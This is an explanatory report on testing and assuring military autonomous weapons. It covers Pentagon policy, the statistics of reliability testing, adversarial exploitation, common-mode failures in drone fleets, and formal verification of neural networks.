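# Testing military autonomous systems against high-regret failures: red teaming, simulation and the limits of trust

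## What defence planners must establish before fielding an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Before armed forces issue most weapons to troops, they test whether the weapons fire, how far they reach and how often they hit. With an autonomous weapon, planners also need to know what it will fire at, in places where nobody has tried it and against an enemy trying to mislead it.

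In November 2014 the US Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, who oversaw weapons purchases, raised a broad version of this problem with the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. He asked which scientific, engineering and policy problems stood in the way of wider military use of autonomy. The board's panel finished gathering information in August 2015, and the Department of Defense cleared its report, the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016), for publication in June 2016.

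The board concluded that the Department should adopt autonomy faster, partly because adversaries could buy much of the same technology. It saw a lack of trust as the main obstacle, and expected that without trust the armed forces would use autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that nobody could carry out in any other way. Yet it also held that a decision to deploy must rest on trust that the systems will perform well in their intended use and that "such use will not result in high-regret ...". This condition applies to all autonomous systems, including supply software, but it matters most for weapons. The first requirement is an ordinary test for any purchase, but the second is much harder to support with trials because it is a claim that something will never, or almost never, happen.

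### An enemy who looks for the weak point

By 2016 companies had long used autonomous machines in warehouses and mines, and the board wanted the Department to learn from their experience. It also listed reasons why that experience would apply only in part. Military units usually can't arrange their surroundings to suit a machine, as companies often can. Companies can also give the machine the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people, which may be impossible in a contested area. And commercial systems rarely face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat them.

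Micah Zenko noted this last difference in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations published when the study appeared. He wrote that autonomous systems were already common in the private sector, where few intelligent adversaries try to corrupt or defeat them. According to the study, an adversary in war may try to neutralise an autonomous system by deceiving it, destroying it, or raising the danger that it will harm civilians or friendly forces. The last method can succeed even if the weapon still works, because it makes using the weapon intolerable.

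The board allowed one "notorious" exception to its rule about commercial systems, cyberspace, but that exception is large. Its own list of commercial successes includes software that detects card fraud and software that keeps spammers out of email accounts, both of which work against determined opponents. A weapon therefore differs because it faces an intelligent enemy and nobody can reverse its errors, whereas a bank can refund a stolen payment and adjust its software the next day.

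To address this, the board wanted red teams at work from the first evaluation of a concept through to operational use. It defined a red team as an independent group that challenges an organisation's doctrine, plans and systems "with the mindset of an adversary". It tied the teams' work to modelling and simulation, in which a system, or a model of it, runs in a computed environment. Simulation lets a red team attack a concept before any hardware exists. The team can try jamming, false sensor signals or a cyber-attack against a model while the designers can still change the concept or drop it. As the design matures, engineers make the model more detailed and the red team attacks again. Later, human operators join the simulation so that the team can also look for weaknesses in how people and machine work together.

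The board also recommended simulation because it judged that conventional testing could not cover every input that might reach an autonomous system during long periods out of contact. It said testers should run thousands of simulated cases, measure performance statistically, and then use live trials of extreme cases to check that the model and the real system behave alike. The board warned that this works only with accurate models, and it noted that some defence programmes built models at the outset but did not update them as the design changed. It also wrote that fast-moving software opens many more points of attack, and that these "will not all be discovered prior to deployment", even with early red teaming.

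### Which weapons count as autonomous

This section's definition of an autonomous weapon system follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further human input. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023) gives Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, as an example of a supervised autonomous weapon. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive.

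A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which then finds its own way to the target. The missile may have considerable autonomy in flight, but it is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends partly on how people use it. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew follow procedures that make it likely that the chosen target will be the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. The 2023 revision added a definition of a "specific target group" that includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank, so a munition that searches an area for any tank of a given model counts as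 autonomous. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revised text, but it did not end the dispute. In July 2026, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

The Defense Science Board defines autonomy differently. It calls a system that follows fixed rules without deviation automated, and says an autonomous one must be able to compose and select its own courses of action. A weapon with quite simple rules could fail the board's definition and still meet the Department's, which depends on who selects the target. The Department's definition is more useful for anyone worried about a missile hitting the wrong aircraft, because simple rules can also select the wrong target.

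### What makes a failure one of high regret

The board used the phrase "high-regret" without defining it, but its examples make the meaning clear enough. A high-regret failure causes severe harm that cannot be undone, such as by killing friendly troops or civilians, or by launching an attack that starts an escalation.

Errors by automated systems differ in how far they can be remedied. If a streaming service recommends the wrong film, the viewer loses a few minutes and picks another, and the service gains a little data about the viewer's taste. If a surveillance drone flies into a hillside, its owner loses money and perhaps the mission, but can buy another drone, and engineers can study the wreck. If a missile homes on a friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew may be dead within seconds, and no later correction can help them.

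The difference matters for testing because developers can learn from errors that do little harm. The film service can be wrong every evening and still be useful, and its developers find faults by letting customers run into them. The drone's maker can tolerate some crashes. The weapon's developers have to find faults before it is fielded, on a test range or in a model, where the conditions that trigger them may never arise.

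Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines a failure as any loss of intended function, whatever the cause. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks among the causes, alongside coding errors and human mistakes, so a developer cannot use enemy deception to excuse a weapon that chased a decoy.

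Neither term means quite the same as a high-regret failure. A missile mistakenly fired at an empty barge is an unintended engagement, but few people will regret it for long. If a defensive system stays idle while an enemy missile strikes the ship, there is no unintended engagement, yet the crew may die. A weapon that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but would be useless. The directive accounts for this tension by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

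### Four kinds of checking

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose a specification requires software to recognise a certain tank in 95 of every 100 photographs from an agreed set. Engineers can verify this in an afternoon by running the software on the photographs and counting the correct answers. They learn little from a pass about how the software will handle a tank under netting, a burnt-out tank or a plywood decoy. If the specification omitted those cases, the software can meet it and still not do what its users need in war.

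Tests also differ in when they happen and who does them. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, mainly to find faults in time to repair them. In operational tests, typical users work the system under realistic combat conditions before the armed forces field it. Testers may then see what happens when a tired soldier with three months' training fails to allow for a two-second display lag that an engineer who knew about it would allow for without thinking. Both verification and validation can draw on either kind of test.

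The Defense Science Board thought that the Department of Defense separated developmental from operational testing too strictly, especially for software that keeps learning after delivery. Such software changes with experience, so the checks it passed at the start will eventually no longer cover how it behaves. The board recommended a continuous cycle of building, testing and changing throughout the system's life. It proposed trying the new methods first in military logistics, where an expert can quickly tell whether a supply plan is good. That was a sensible place to begin, but logistics software is about as far from a weapon as military software gets. In combat, bad decisions do more harm than in logistics, and the right decision may be unclear even afterwards.

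### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, together with realistic developmental and operational testing. This applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, and it applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes. The evidence has to support three conclusions:

- The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
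- It completes its engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, and otherwise breaks off or seeks further input from an operator.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and the consequences of failures.

The word "adaptive" in the first of these makes testing much harder, because an adaptive enemy watches what the weapon does and then tries something else. Testers can set up a known jammer or decoy and record the result, but a fixed list of countermeasures does not represent such an enemy. The directive also calls for repeated cyber testing and for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts of a system, or several systems, act together. It does not specify how much testing is enough, but plans must aim at a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended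 engagement", so a weapon that could bring down an airliner needs stronger evidence than one that could only waste a round.

Testing continues after the first operational tests. Testers must check that any later change to the system has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can be in, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order further tests of each one. If a change alters how the system moves between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes outside the weapon, since a missile with unchanged software may need new tests after moving to a different theatre.

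Scharre reports that the 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, whereas the 2023 revision requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls "a softer requirement". The softening is not complete, since the revised section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" the same result. The old wording demanded more than testers could honestly deliver, because no programme of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who has yet to act. But the revised directive gives no figure for "sufficient" confidence and leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la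 IA*.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Defense Science Board distinguished a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it, because a weapon can be better or worse than people believe. Trustworthiness is the system's competence, reliability and integrity in a given use, so the same weapon may be trustworthy on the open sea and untrustworthy in a strait full of fishing boats. Trust is the confidence that people have in the system, and the board included designers, testers, policymakers, legislators and the public as well as operators and commanders.

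Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. An operator who trusts a weapon too much lets it fire when he should have stopped it, and one who trusts it too little may switch it off as a real missile approaches. The board expected both errors to lead to misuse. It wanted each system to show its users during a mission whether it is still working within its competence, and to keep a record for investigators to read afterwards.

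In many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the board wrote, the crew were trying to do one thing, such as stay on the approach path to the runway, while the flight computer was doing something else, such as breaking off the landing. The computer was working normally, so a bench test might have found no fault in it. The danger came from what the pilots believed it was doing, and to discover that, testers have to put pilots in the cockpit and watch them.

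## What testing can and cannot show: the statistics

Directive 3000.09 does not quantify the "sufficient confidence" it requires, but statisticians can calculate how many trials such a standard would take, at least for a weapon that nobody is trying to defeat. The calculation explains why testers can support claims about failures that happen once in a hundred engagements but not once in a hundred million.

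### How many successes a claim needs

Let p be the chance that the system fails in a single trial. It succeeds with probability 1 − p, and if the trials do not affect one another, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n successes and no failures want to rule out high values of p. By the usual convention they rule out any value under which so clean a record would have been a stroke of luck, with a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

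n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

| Claim: the system fails less often than | Failure-free trials needed (95% confidence) | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 820 years |

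Thirty live firings of an expensive missile would be a costly programme. If all 30 succeeded, they would support only the claim that the missile fails less than about one time in ten.

The 95% means that if the weapon did fail as often as once in 1,000 trials, 95 of every 100 test programmes of this length would produce at least one failure. It is not the probability that the weapon is safe. Testers who see one failure need about 4,700 trials, instead of 3,000, to support the same limit of one failure in 1,000.

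The formula depends on several assumptions, each harder to meet with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle. The trials must be independent, so 1,000 runs over one stretch of desert on one morning count as far fewer than 1,000. Testers must sample conditions in the proportions the weapon will meet in use. The software must stay the same throughout, so the count restarts from zero whenever engineers repair a fault. Testers must also be able to tell, for every trial, whether the system did the right thing. That is much harder when a simulated drone does not attack a truck that may or may not be carrying soldiers than when a round misses a target board.

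### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation ran into this problem decades ago, when computers were taking over flight controls and regulators wanted such equipment to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such a rate. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still be poor evidence of the true rate.

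Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by measuring a program's failure rate after removing each bug and extending the trend. In one experiment whose data they used, removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before it, and finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that testers needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

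Littlewood and Strigini had independently reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered good engineering practice and redundant design as well as testing, and found that even the combined evidence often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

These results do not transfer directly to weapons. A flight computer takes in ten or more inputs every second for years, whereas a munition may make only one important decision, and the directive sets no one-in-a-billion requirement. An armed force that would accept one wrongful engagement in 1,000 needs 3,000 clean trials, which a simulator can run in an afternoon. But if that force fires 10,000 of the munitions in a war, it should expect up to ten wrongful engagements. To expect no more than one wrongful engagement per hundred such wars, it would have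 to support a claim of one in a million, which takes three million trials without a failure.

Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, so three million simulated trials are now feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this when they looked back at their argument after 20 years, but they thought confidence would then depend on whether the simulated environment is right and whether the program that scores the results can recognise a failure. If testers are only 90% sure that the simulator represents the real conditions, no number of simulated trials can give them more than 90% confidence in a claim that rests on those trials alone.

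In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid, though some readers had oversimplified it. These readers cited them as saying that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure rate better than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had set no such limit, and called the idea of a single limit for all systems absurd, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. Requirements had also grown stricter. The safety system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

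A system that cannot be shown to have a low failure rate may still have one. Airliners fly safely although nobody ever proved the one-in-a-billion figure in advance. Strigini (2025) made this point in a talk to dependability researchers, calling the record of scheduled air transport remarkably safe. But airlines gather millions of flight hours in which investigators can find the remaining faults, and no one is trying to trigger them. An autonomous weapon may spend years in storage and first meet its real operating conditions when a war begins.

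### Conditions that nobody can list or weigh

Testing is also difficult even when the required failure rate is not extreme. A system's state space is the set of all combinations of inputs, internal memory, mission and surroundings in which it may have to act. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) studied this problem for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Their paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, concludes that when the state space becomes very large, testers can neither list the combinations nor sample them in the ordinary way.

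A few dozen factors can produce too many combinations to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors for testers to consider, such as temperature, cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, radio traffic, friendly units and enemy actions, and puts the total at "billions to trillions of combinations". Forty factors with only two settings each yield just over a trillion. A simulator running 1,000 trials a second would need about 35 years to test each combination once.

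With older equipment, testers do not have to test every combination, because they can use physics to estimate the results in between. If they know how far a gun fires at 20 degrees and at 30, they can work out the range at 25. They cannot rely on such estimates for software that has learned from examples. The guidebook describes a vehicle that might stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, because its vision software learned the colour of stop signs and ignored the shape. Trials with stop signs would not reveal this, nor would any number of trials on roads without red objects.

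Sparrow and colleagues compare this with a radar that detects moving targets by the shift in frequency of the returning signal. Engineers know in advance that the radar will detect fast vehicles more easily than slow ones, and that it may not be able to tell a stationary vehicle from certain backgrounds, so they know where to concentrate their trials. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems will be easy and which will be hard.

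Even so, a large state space does not by itself rule out statistical testing. The number of trials needed does not depend on the number of possible conditions, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a country of 300 million people than for one of ten million. A random sample of 3,000 conditions would support the claim of one in 1,000 even if there were trillions to choose from. But the sample must be drawn at random according to how often each condition occurs in use, and Sparrow and colleagues point out that these proportions are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". This is the stronger half of their argument, because faster computers would not solve the problem.

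A weapon's measured failure rate depends heavily on the mix of conditions in its trials. Suppose a weapon misidentifies its target once in 20 engagements in fog and once in 10,000 in clear air. If testers run 1% of their trials in fog, they will measure about six failures in 10,000. If the weapon is then used on a coast where fog covers 30% of engagements, it will fail about 150 times in 10,000, some 25 times as often, because fog is more common there. Testers can run more trials in rare conditions and correct the result afterwards, a method called importance sampling, but to make the correction they need to know how common fog will be.

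There is reason to think that the error usually makes a weapon look more reliable than it is. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that armed forces most need autonomy in the conditions where current AI models are most fragile and humans are least able to act as a backstop. Commanders will send autonomous drones where jamming has cut the radio links, because elsewhere they can use remotely piloted ones. If ARI is right, trials on a quiet range with good communications overstate how well the weapon will perform where commanders choose to use it.

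Testers can at least measure which combinations they have tried. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presented ways of doing so at a workshop for the country's nuclear regulator, and stressed that rare combinations of inputs cause failures. Testing all trillion combinations of 40 two-way factors is impractical, but as few as nine well-chosen trials will include every pair of settings at least once. These few trials can expose a fault that appears whenever two conditions coincide, such as snow and a low sun. They may still miss a fault that also requires a friendly vehicle in the frame, and they don't provide a failure rate, because they don't reflect how often each combination occurs in real use.

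Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers will have to look inside the system as well as count its successes. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Writing before the investigators had reported, they suggested that the software might have mistaken her for something harmless such as a plastic bag, misjudged where she was, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the safety driver. A count of trials would record any of these as one failure, but each would recur in different circumstances and need a different repair.

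#### The precedent of explosives

Armed forces already field dangerous equipment whose failure rates nobody could confirm by testing. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons that contain explosives. Before troops receive them, analysts must establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a set limit, typically one in a million or one in ten million. Confirming those limits by trial would take between three million and 30 million firings without an accident. Analysts instead assemble all the available evidence into an argument that the weapon is safe, known as an assurance case. Procedures in flight safety and medical devices use a similar approach.

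The precedent applies to autonomous weapons only to the extent that engineers can analyze their failures as credibly. Engineers can reach a very low failure rate by combining safeguards that fail for separate reasons. If a fuze has two mechanical locks and each fails once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together about once in a million, and testers can check each lock with 3,000 trials. Engineers can defend multiplying the two rates when the locks are physically separate and they understand how each one breaks. They have no comparable account of how image-recognition software comes to mistake a tractor for a tank, so they cannot yet divide that failure into parts they can test separately.

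### What an enemy does to an average

An autonomous weapon might encounter 1,000 equally likely conditions and always fail in exactly one of them, a failure rate of 0.1%. If testers run 1,000 trials with conditions drawn at random, each trial has a 99.9% chance of missing the flawed condition. The chance that every trial misses it, and the testers report a perfect record, is 0.999^1000, or 37%.

That outcome would be tolerable in peacetime, because the system works 999 times in 1,000. Suppose an enemy learns which condition defeats the system and can create it, perhaps by fixing a certain pattern of panels to his vehicles. Every engagement then takes place in that condition, and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Even if he creates the condition in only one engagement in a hundred, the system fails at about 11 times its average rate.

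The testers measured the average correctly, but it is an average over conditions that arise by chance, and the enemy chooses conditions deliberately. More random trials would not fix the prediction. Even if the flaw occurred in only one of a million conditions, and the testers had run three million random trials, an enemy who found it would have just as much success. How often a flaw appears in war depends mostly on how hard it is to find and trigger, not on how rare it is in nature. An enemy cannot make it snow, but he can paint a roof, switch on a jammer or wait for fog before he attacks.

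Testers also have a harder task than the enemy, because they must find every condition that defeats the system, while the enemy needs only one. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 conditions defeat it. After 1,000 random trials, the testers will on average have missed between three and four of them, and they have only about a 1% chance of having found all ten. The enemy may also be able to narrow the search by capturing a specimen, watching how it behaves in combat or buying similar components. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that small, clever changes to the inputs can easily deceive learned software, and that an autonomous system may have no human operator to notice that something looks wrong. Later sections describe experiments on how often such attacks succeed.

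Because an enemy can choose the conditions, testers need to know the weapon's worst result, not its average one. They have to ask whether an opponent could create any condition in which the weapon does something unacceptable. Random trials may turn up such a condition, but they can't rule one out, because a long run of successes shows only that failures are uncommon among the conditions the testers sampled. Red teams are meant to fill this gap by looking for failures deliberately.

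#### Why a test result ages

Because the enemy adapts, conditions in the second month of a war differ from those in the first. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, also written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe exploitation as a constantly evolving battle. They suggest that testers may have to measure how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit a system and how quickly the system's owners can counter it, rather than check weapons against a fixed list of enemy tricks.

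Suppose an enemy needs 30 days after each software update to find a new weakness in a weapon, and the weapon's owners then need 90 days to notice the exploit, repair the fault and send out the next update. The enemy can exploit the weapon for 90 days in every 120, or three-quarters of the time. If the owners cut their response time to ten days, this falls to ten days in every 40, or a quarter of the time.

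Statistical testing slows repairs, because each repair changes the software and restarts the count of trials. At ten live trials a day, the 3,000 trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 take ten months, in which time this enemy could find ten new weaknesses. Owners who want to keep up will have to rely on simulation for most of the retesting or release repairs with much less evidence than they had for the original weapon.

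A weapon's users can also make its test results out of date. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that the US armed forces designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews who needed to hit moving vehicles were resourceful and worked out techniques for doing it with the same bomb. If commanders give an autonomous weapon a similar new task, it will face conditions that its testers never sampled, with no crew on hand to adapt the method.

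Software that continues to learn after delivery can degrade without anyone modifying it. The guidebook gives a hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may then keep it off drivable brown ground.

### Five hundred identical drones

An armed force rarely buys just one autonomous weapon. If it sends 500 identical drones on a mission, and each has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. The cause of the failures doesn't change that average, but it greatly changes what can happen on a given day.

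If the drones fail independently, for example because one has a cracked solder joint and another has a dirty lens, the commander has about a 61% chance of no wrongful attack. Five or more wrongful attacks would happen in roughly two missions out of 10,000. The chance that all 500 drones fail together is negligible, at about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

Suppose instead that the failures come from one software flaw that every drone shares, and that one mission in 1,000 triggers it. In 999 missions nothing goes wrong, and in the other all 500 drones attack the wrong targets. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. A commander can allow for scattered failures by sending a few extra drones, but this doesn't help against a shared flaw because the extra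 drones have it too.

A report that gives only the expected number of failures doesn't show this difference, which is what matters for high-regret failures. An inquiry can deal with one mistaken attack, but five hundred in ten minutes could wipe out a friendly unit or start a wider war before anyone understood what was happening. An enemy also has far more reason to look for a flaw that every drone shares, since finding it once is enough to defeat them all, and can then trigger it whenever it suits them.

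Shared flaws also mean that testers can't count every flight as an independent trial. If 500 copies run the same software and each flies once under the same conditions, testers learn little more about the software's flaws than they would from flying one copy. The 500 flights do provide evidence about faults that vary between copies, such as loose wires and bad batteries.

Machines that share a design can all fail in the same way. In early 2018, two Tesla cars on "autopilot" ran into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour in separate accidents. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the cars' radar gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that Tesla had designed the system to ignore them and left the driver to avoid real obstacles. The cars were probably working as intended, and any other car with the same design would have treated a parked fire engine the same way.

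Software written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs, so giving different machines different software may not keep them from failing together. Engineers have tried this approach inside single systems, with three versions of a program voting on each decision. Butler and Finelli show that if each version errs once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment they describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having 27 versions of a program written and running them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Separate teams can misread the same specification or make mistakes on the same hard case.

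Testers also cannot confirm that two versions are different enough. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and report that the system is several hundred times safer than it is. Mixing software versions in a fleet of 500 drones probably lowers the chance that they all fail at once, but testers cannot feasibly run enough trials to measure by how much.

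### Which systems remain testable

These limits on testing don't apply to every machine that acts without an operator. Sparrow and colleagues exempt systems that compare a reading from an easily understood sensor with a threshold, or that combine a few sensors in a simple way. An anti-lock brake releases the wheel automatically, and engineers can test it by long-established methods because its state space has few dimensions. As designers add sensors and give the software more to control, testing every case eventually becomes impossible. Sparrow and colleagues expect that some near-term military systems, which add only a little autonomy to an existing vehicle, will remain manageable to test.

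Butler and Finelli found that testers could also confirm extreme reliability in a system that rarely receives inputs but that a computer can test quickly. If the system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this was of little use for flight controls, which can't be slowed down, but some parts of a weapon make only one decision per mission. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

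A cut-off that prevents a drone from firing outside an agreed area and period has three inputs: latitude, longitude and time. If testers divide each into 100 steps, there are a million combinations, and a computer that takes a tenth of a second for each can try them all in little more than a day. Because this exhaustive testing includes every combination, the testers don't need to know how often each will occur, and an enemy can't pick one they haven't tried. This holds as long as the list of inputs is complete and the software does nothing unexpected between the steps.

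Narrow systems can still go wrong when their information is incomplete. The trials show that the cut-off responds correctly to the position it receives, but if an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite signal, it may treat the false position as correct and fire ten miles outside the permitted area. A homing weapon that attacks any transmitter on a given radar frequency has a similar weakness. Testers can check its one threshold thoroughly in a laboratory, but a fishing boat may carry a radar on the same frequency, and the weapon has no input that would distinguish the boat from a warship. Sparrow and colleagues call this an incomplete world-model, in which everything the machine has recorded is true but a fact needed for a good decision is missing.

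## Mathematical proof and run-time safeguards

Exhaustive testing works for a cut-off with three inputs, but not for software with several dozen. Engineers can use two other methods that do not depend on sampling. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every input. Run-time assurance leaves the complex software unproved and adds a simple, trusted monitor that takes over before the software crosses a safety limit.

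### From a model to a proof

Engineers begin formal verification by writing a model of the system that sets out the states it can be in and how each state leads to the next. They then state a property in logic, such as "at every step, the drone is inside the boundary". A verification tool tries to prove that the property holds in every state the model can reach. If the property is false, the tool may find a counterexample, a sequence of steps that takes the drone outside the boundary, which the engineers can use to repair the design.

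The Department of Defense describes several such techniques in its 2025 guidebook. In model checking, a tool automatically explores a finite model. In theorem proving, an engineer uses interactive software to build a proof, which can cover infinitely many states. The engineer might prove that the drone starts inside the area with room to brake, and that if this is true at one step, it will be true at the next. Then no sequence of steps, however long, takes the drone outside.

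Engineers have applied these methods to parts of flight software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) mentions proofs about the controllers that keep a spacecraft pointing the right way and the logic that switches a vehicle into automatic manoeuvres. In both cases people wrote the rules and understand the physics. Even then, someone has to state exactly what the software must do, which the paper, quoting another work, calls "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck".

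The guidebook warns that formal verification needs expensive specialists, requires heavy computation for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The guidebook also says the method ensures predictable behaviour "even in complex and unforeseen situations", which is an overstatement because, as the same chapter explains, a proof covers the circumstances that the specification defines. A proof based on a model without a jammer, for example, does not cover jamming.

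### Proofs about neural networks

Much target-recognition software consists of neural networks, which programmers do not write rule by rule. In the most common kind, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. A tool could in principle check each pattern separately, but a network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90.

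Practical tools calculate ranges instead. If an input lies between 0 and 1, the tool works out the range of each neuron in turn until it reaches the output. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same input and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges will give a range of −1 to 1. If it splits the input range in half and analyses each half separately, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. Better tools also track how neurons vary together and split only where necessary, but a large network can still require too many splits to compute.

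Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems. The next edition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, drew eleven teams and included these problems:

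| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | The advice obeys a given rule throughout stated ranges of the inputs |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Small vision transformers, which label photographs | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
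| VGG16, which also labels photographs | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | The label survives set changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

A problem's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved it. But progress on the small networks is clear enough. When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu problems, each took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

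The claims become much weaker as the networks grow. A tool can try to cover every state in a control task with a handful of inputs, but for image recognition it covers only images very close to one photograph. One set of problems tests whether a network will still recognise an object if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers in a fifth of a microsecond. A stable label can also be wrong, and the two transformers in the table label only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

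The tools can also be wrong. The organisers deduct 150 points for a false answer and award only ten for a right one, and they include artificial problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Many tools analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a counterexample very close to the limit counts may depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

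### Properties that nobody can write down

The rule "never leave this area" is easy to state formally. The drone's position is a pair of numbers, the boundary is a line on a map, and the rule is an inequality between them. Engineers can write "never fire after 16:00" in the same way.

The rule "never attack a civilian" cannot be translated into a mathematical property of the network. The network receives pixel values, so an engineer would have to specify which combinations of them show a civilian. An engineer who could do that would already have a perfect recogniser and would not need the network. Even a perfect description of the image might not be enough, because a farmer carrying a rifle to protect his goats and a fighter carrying one to an ambush can look exactly alike.

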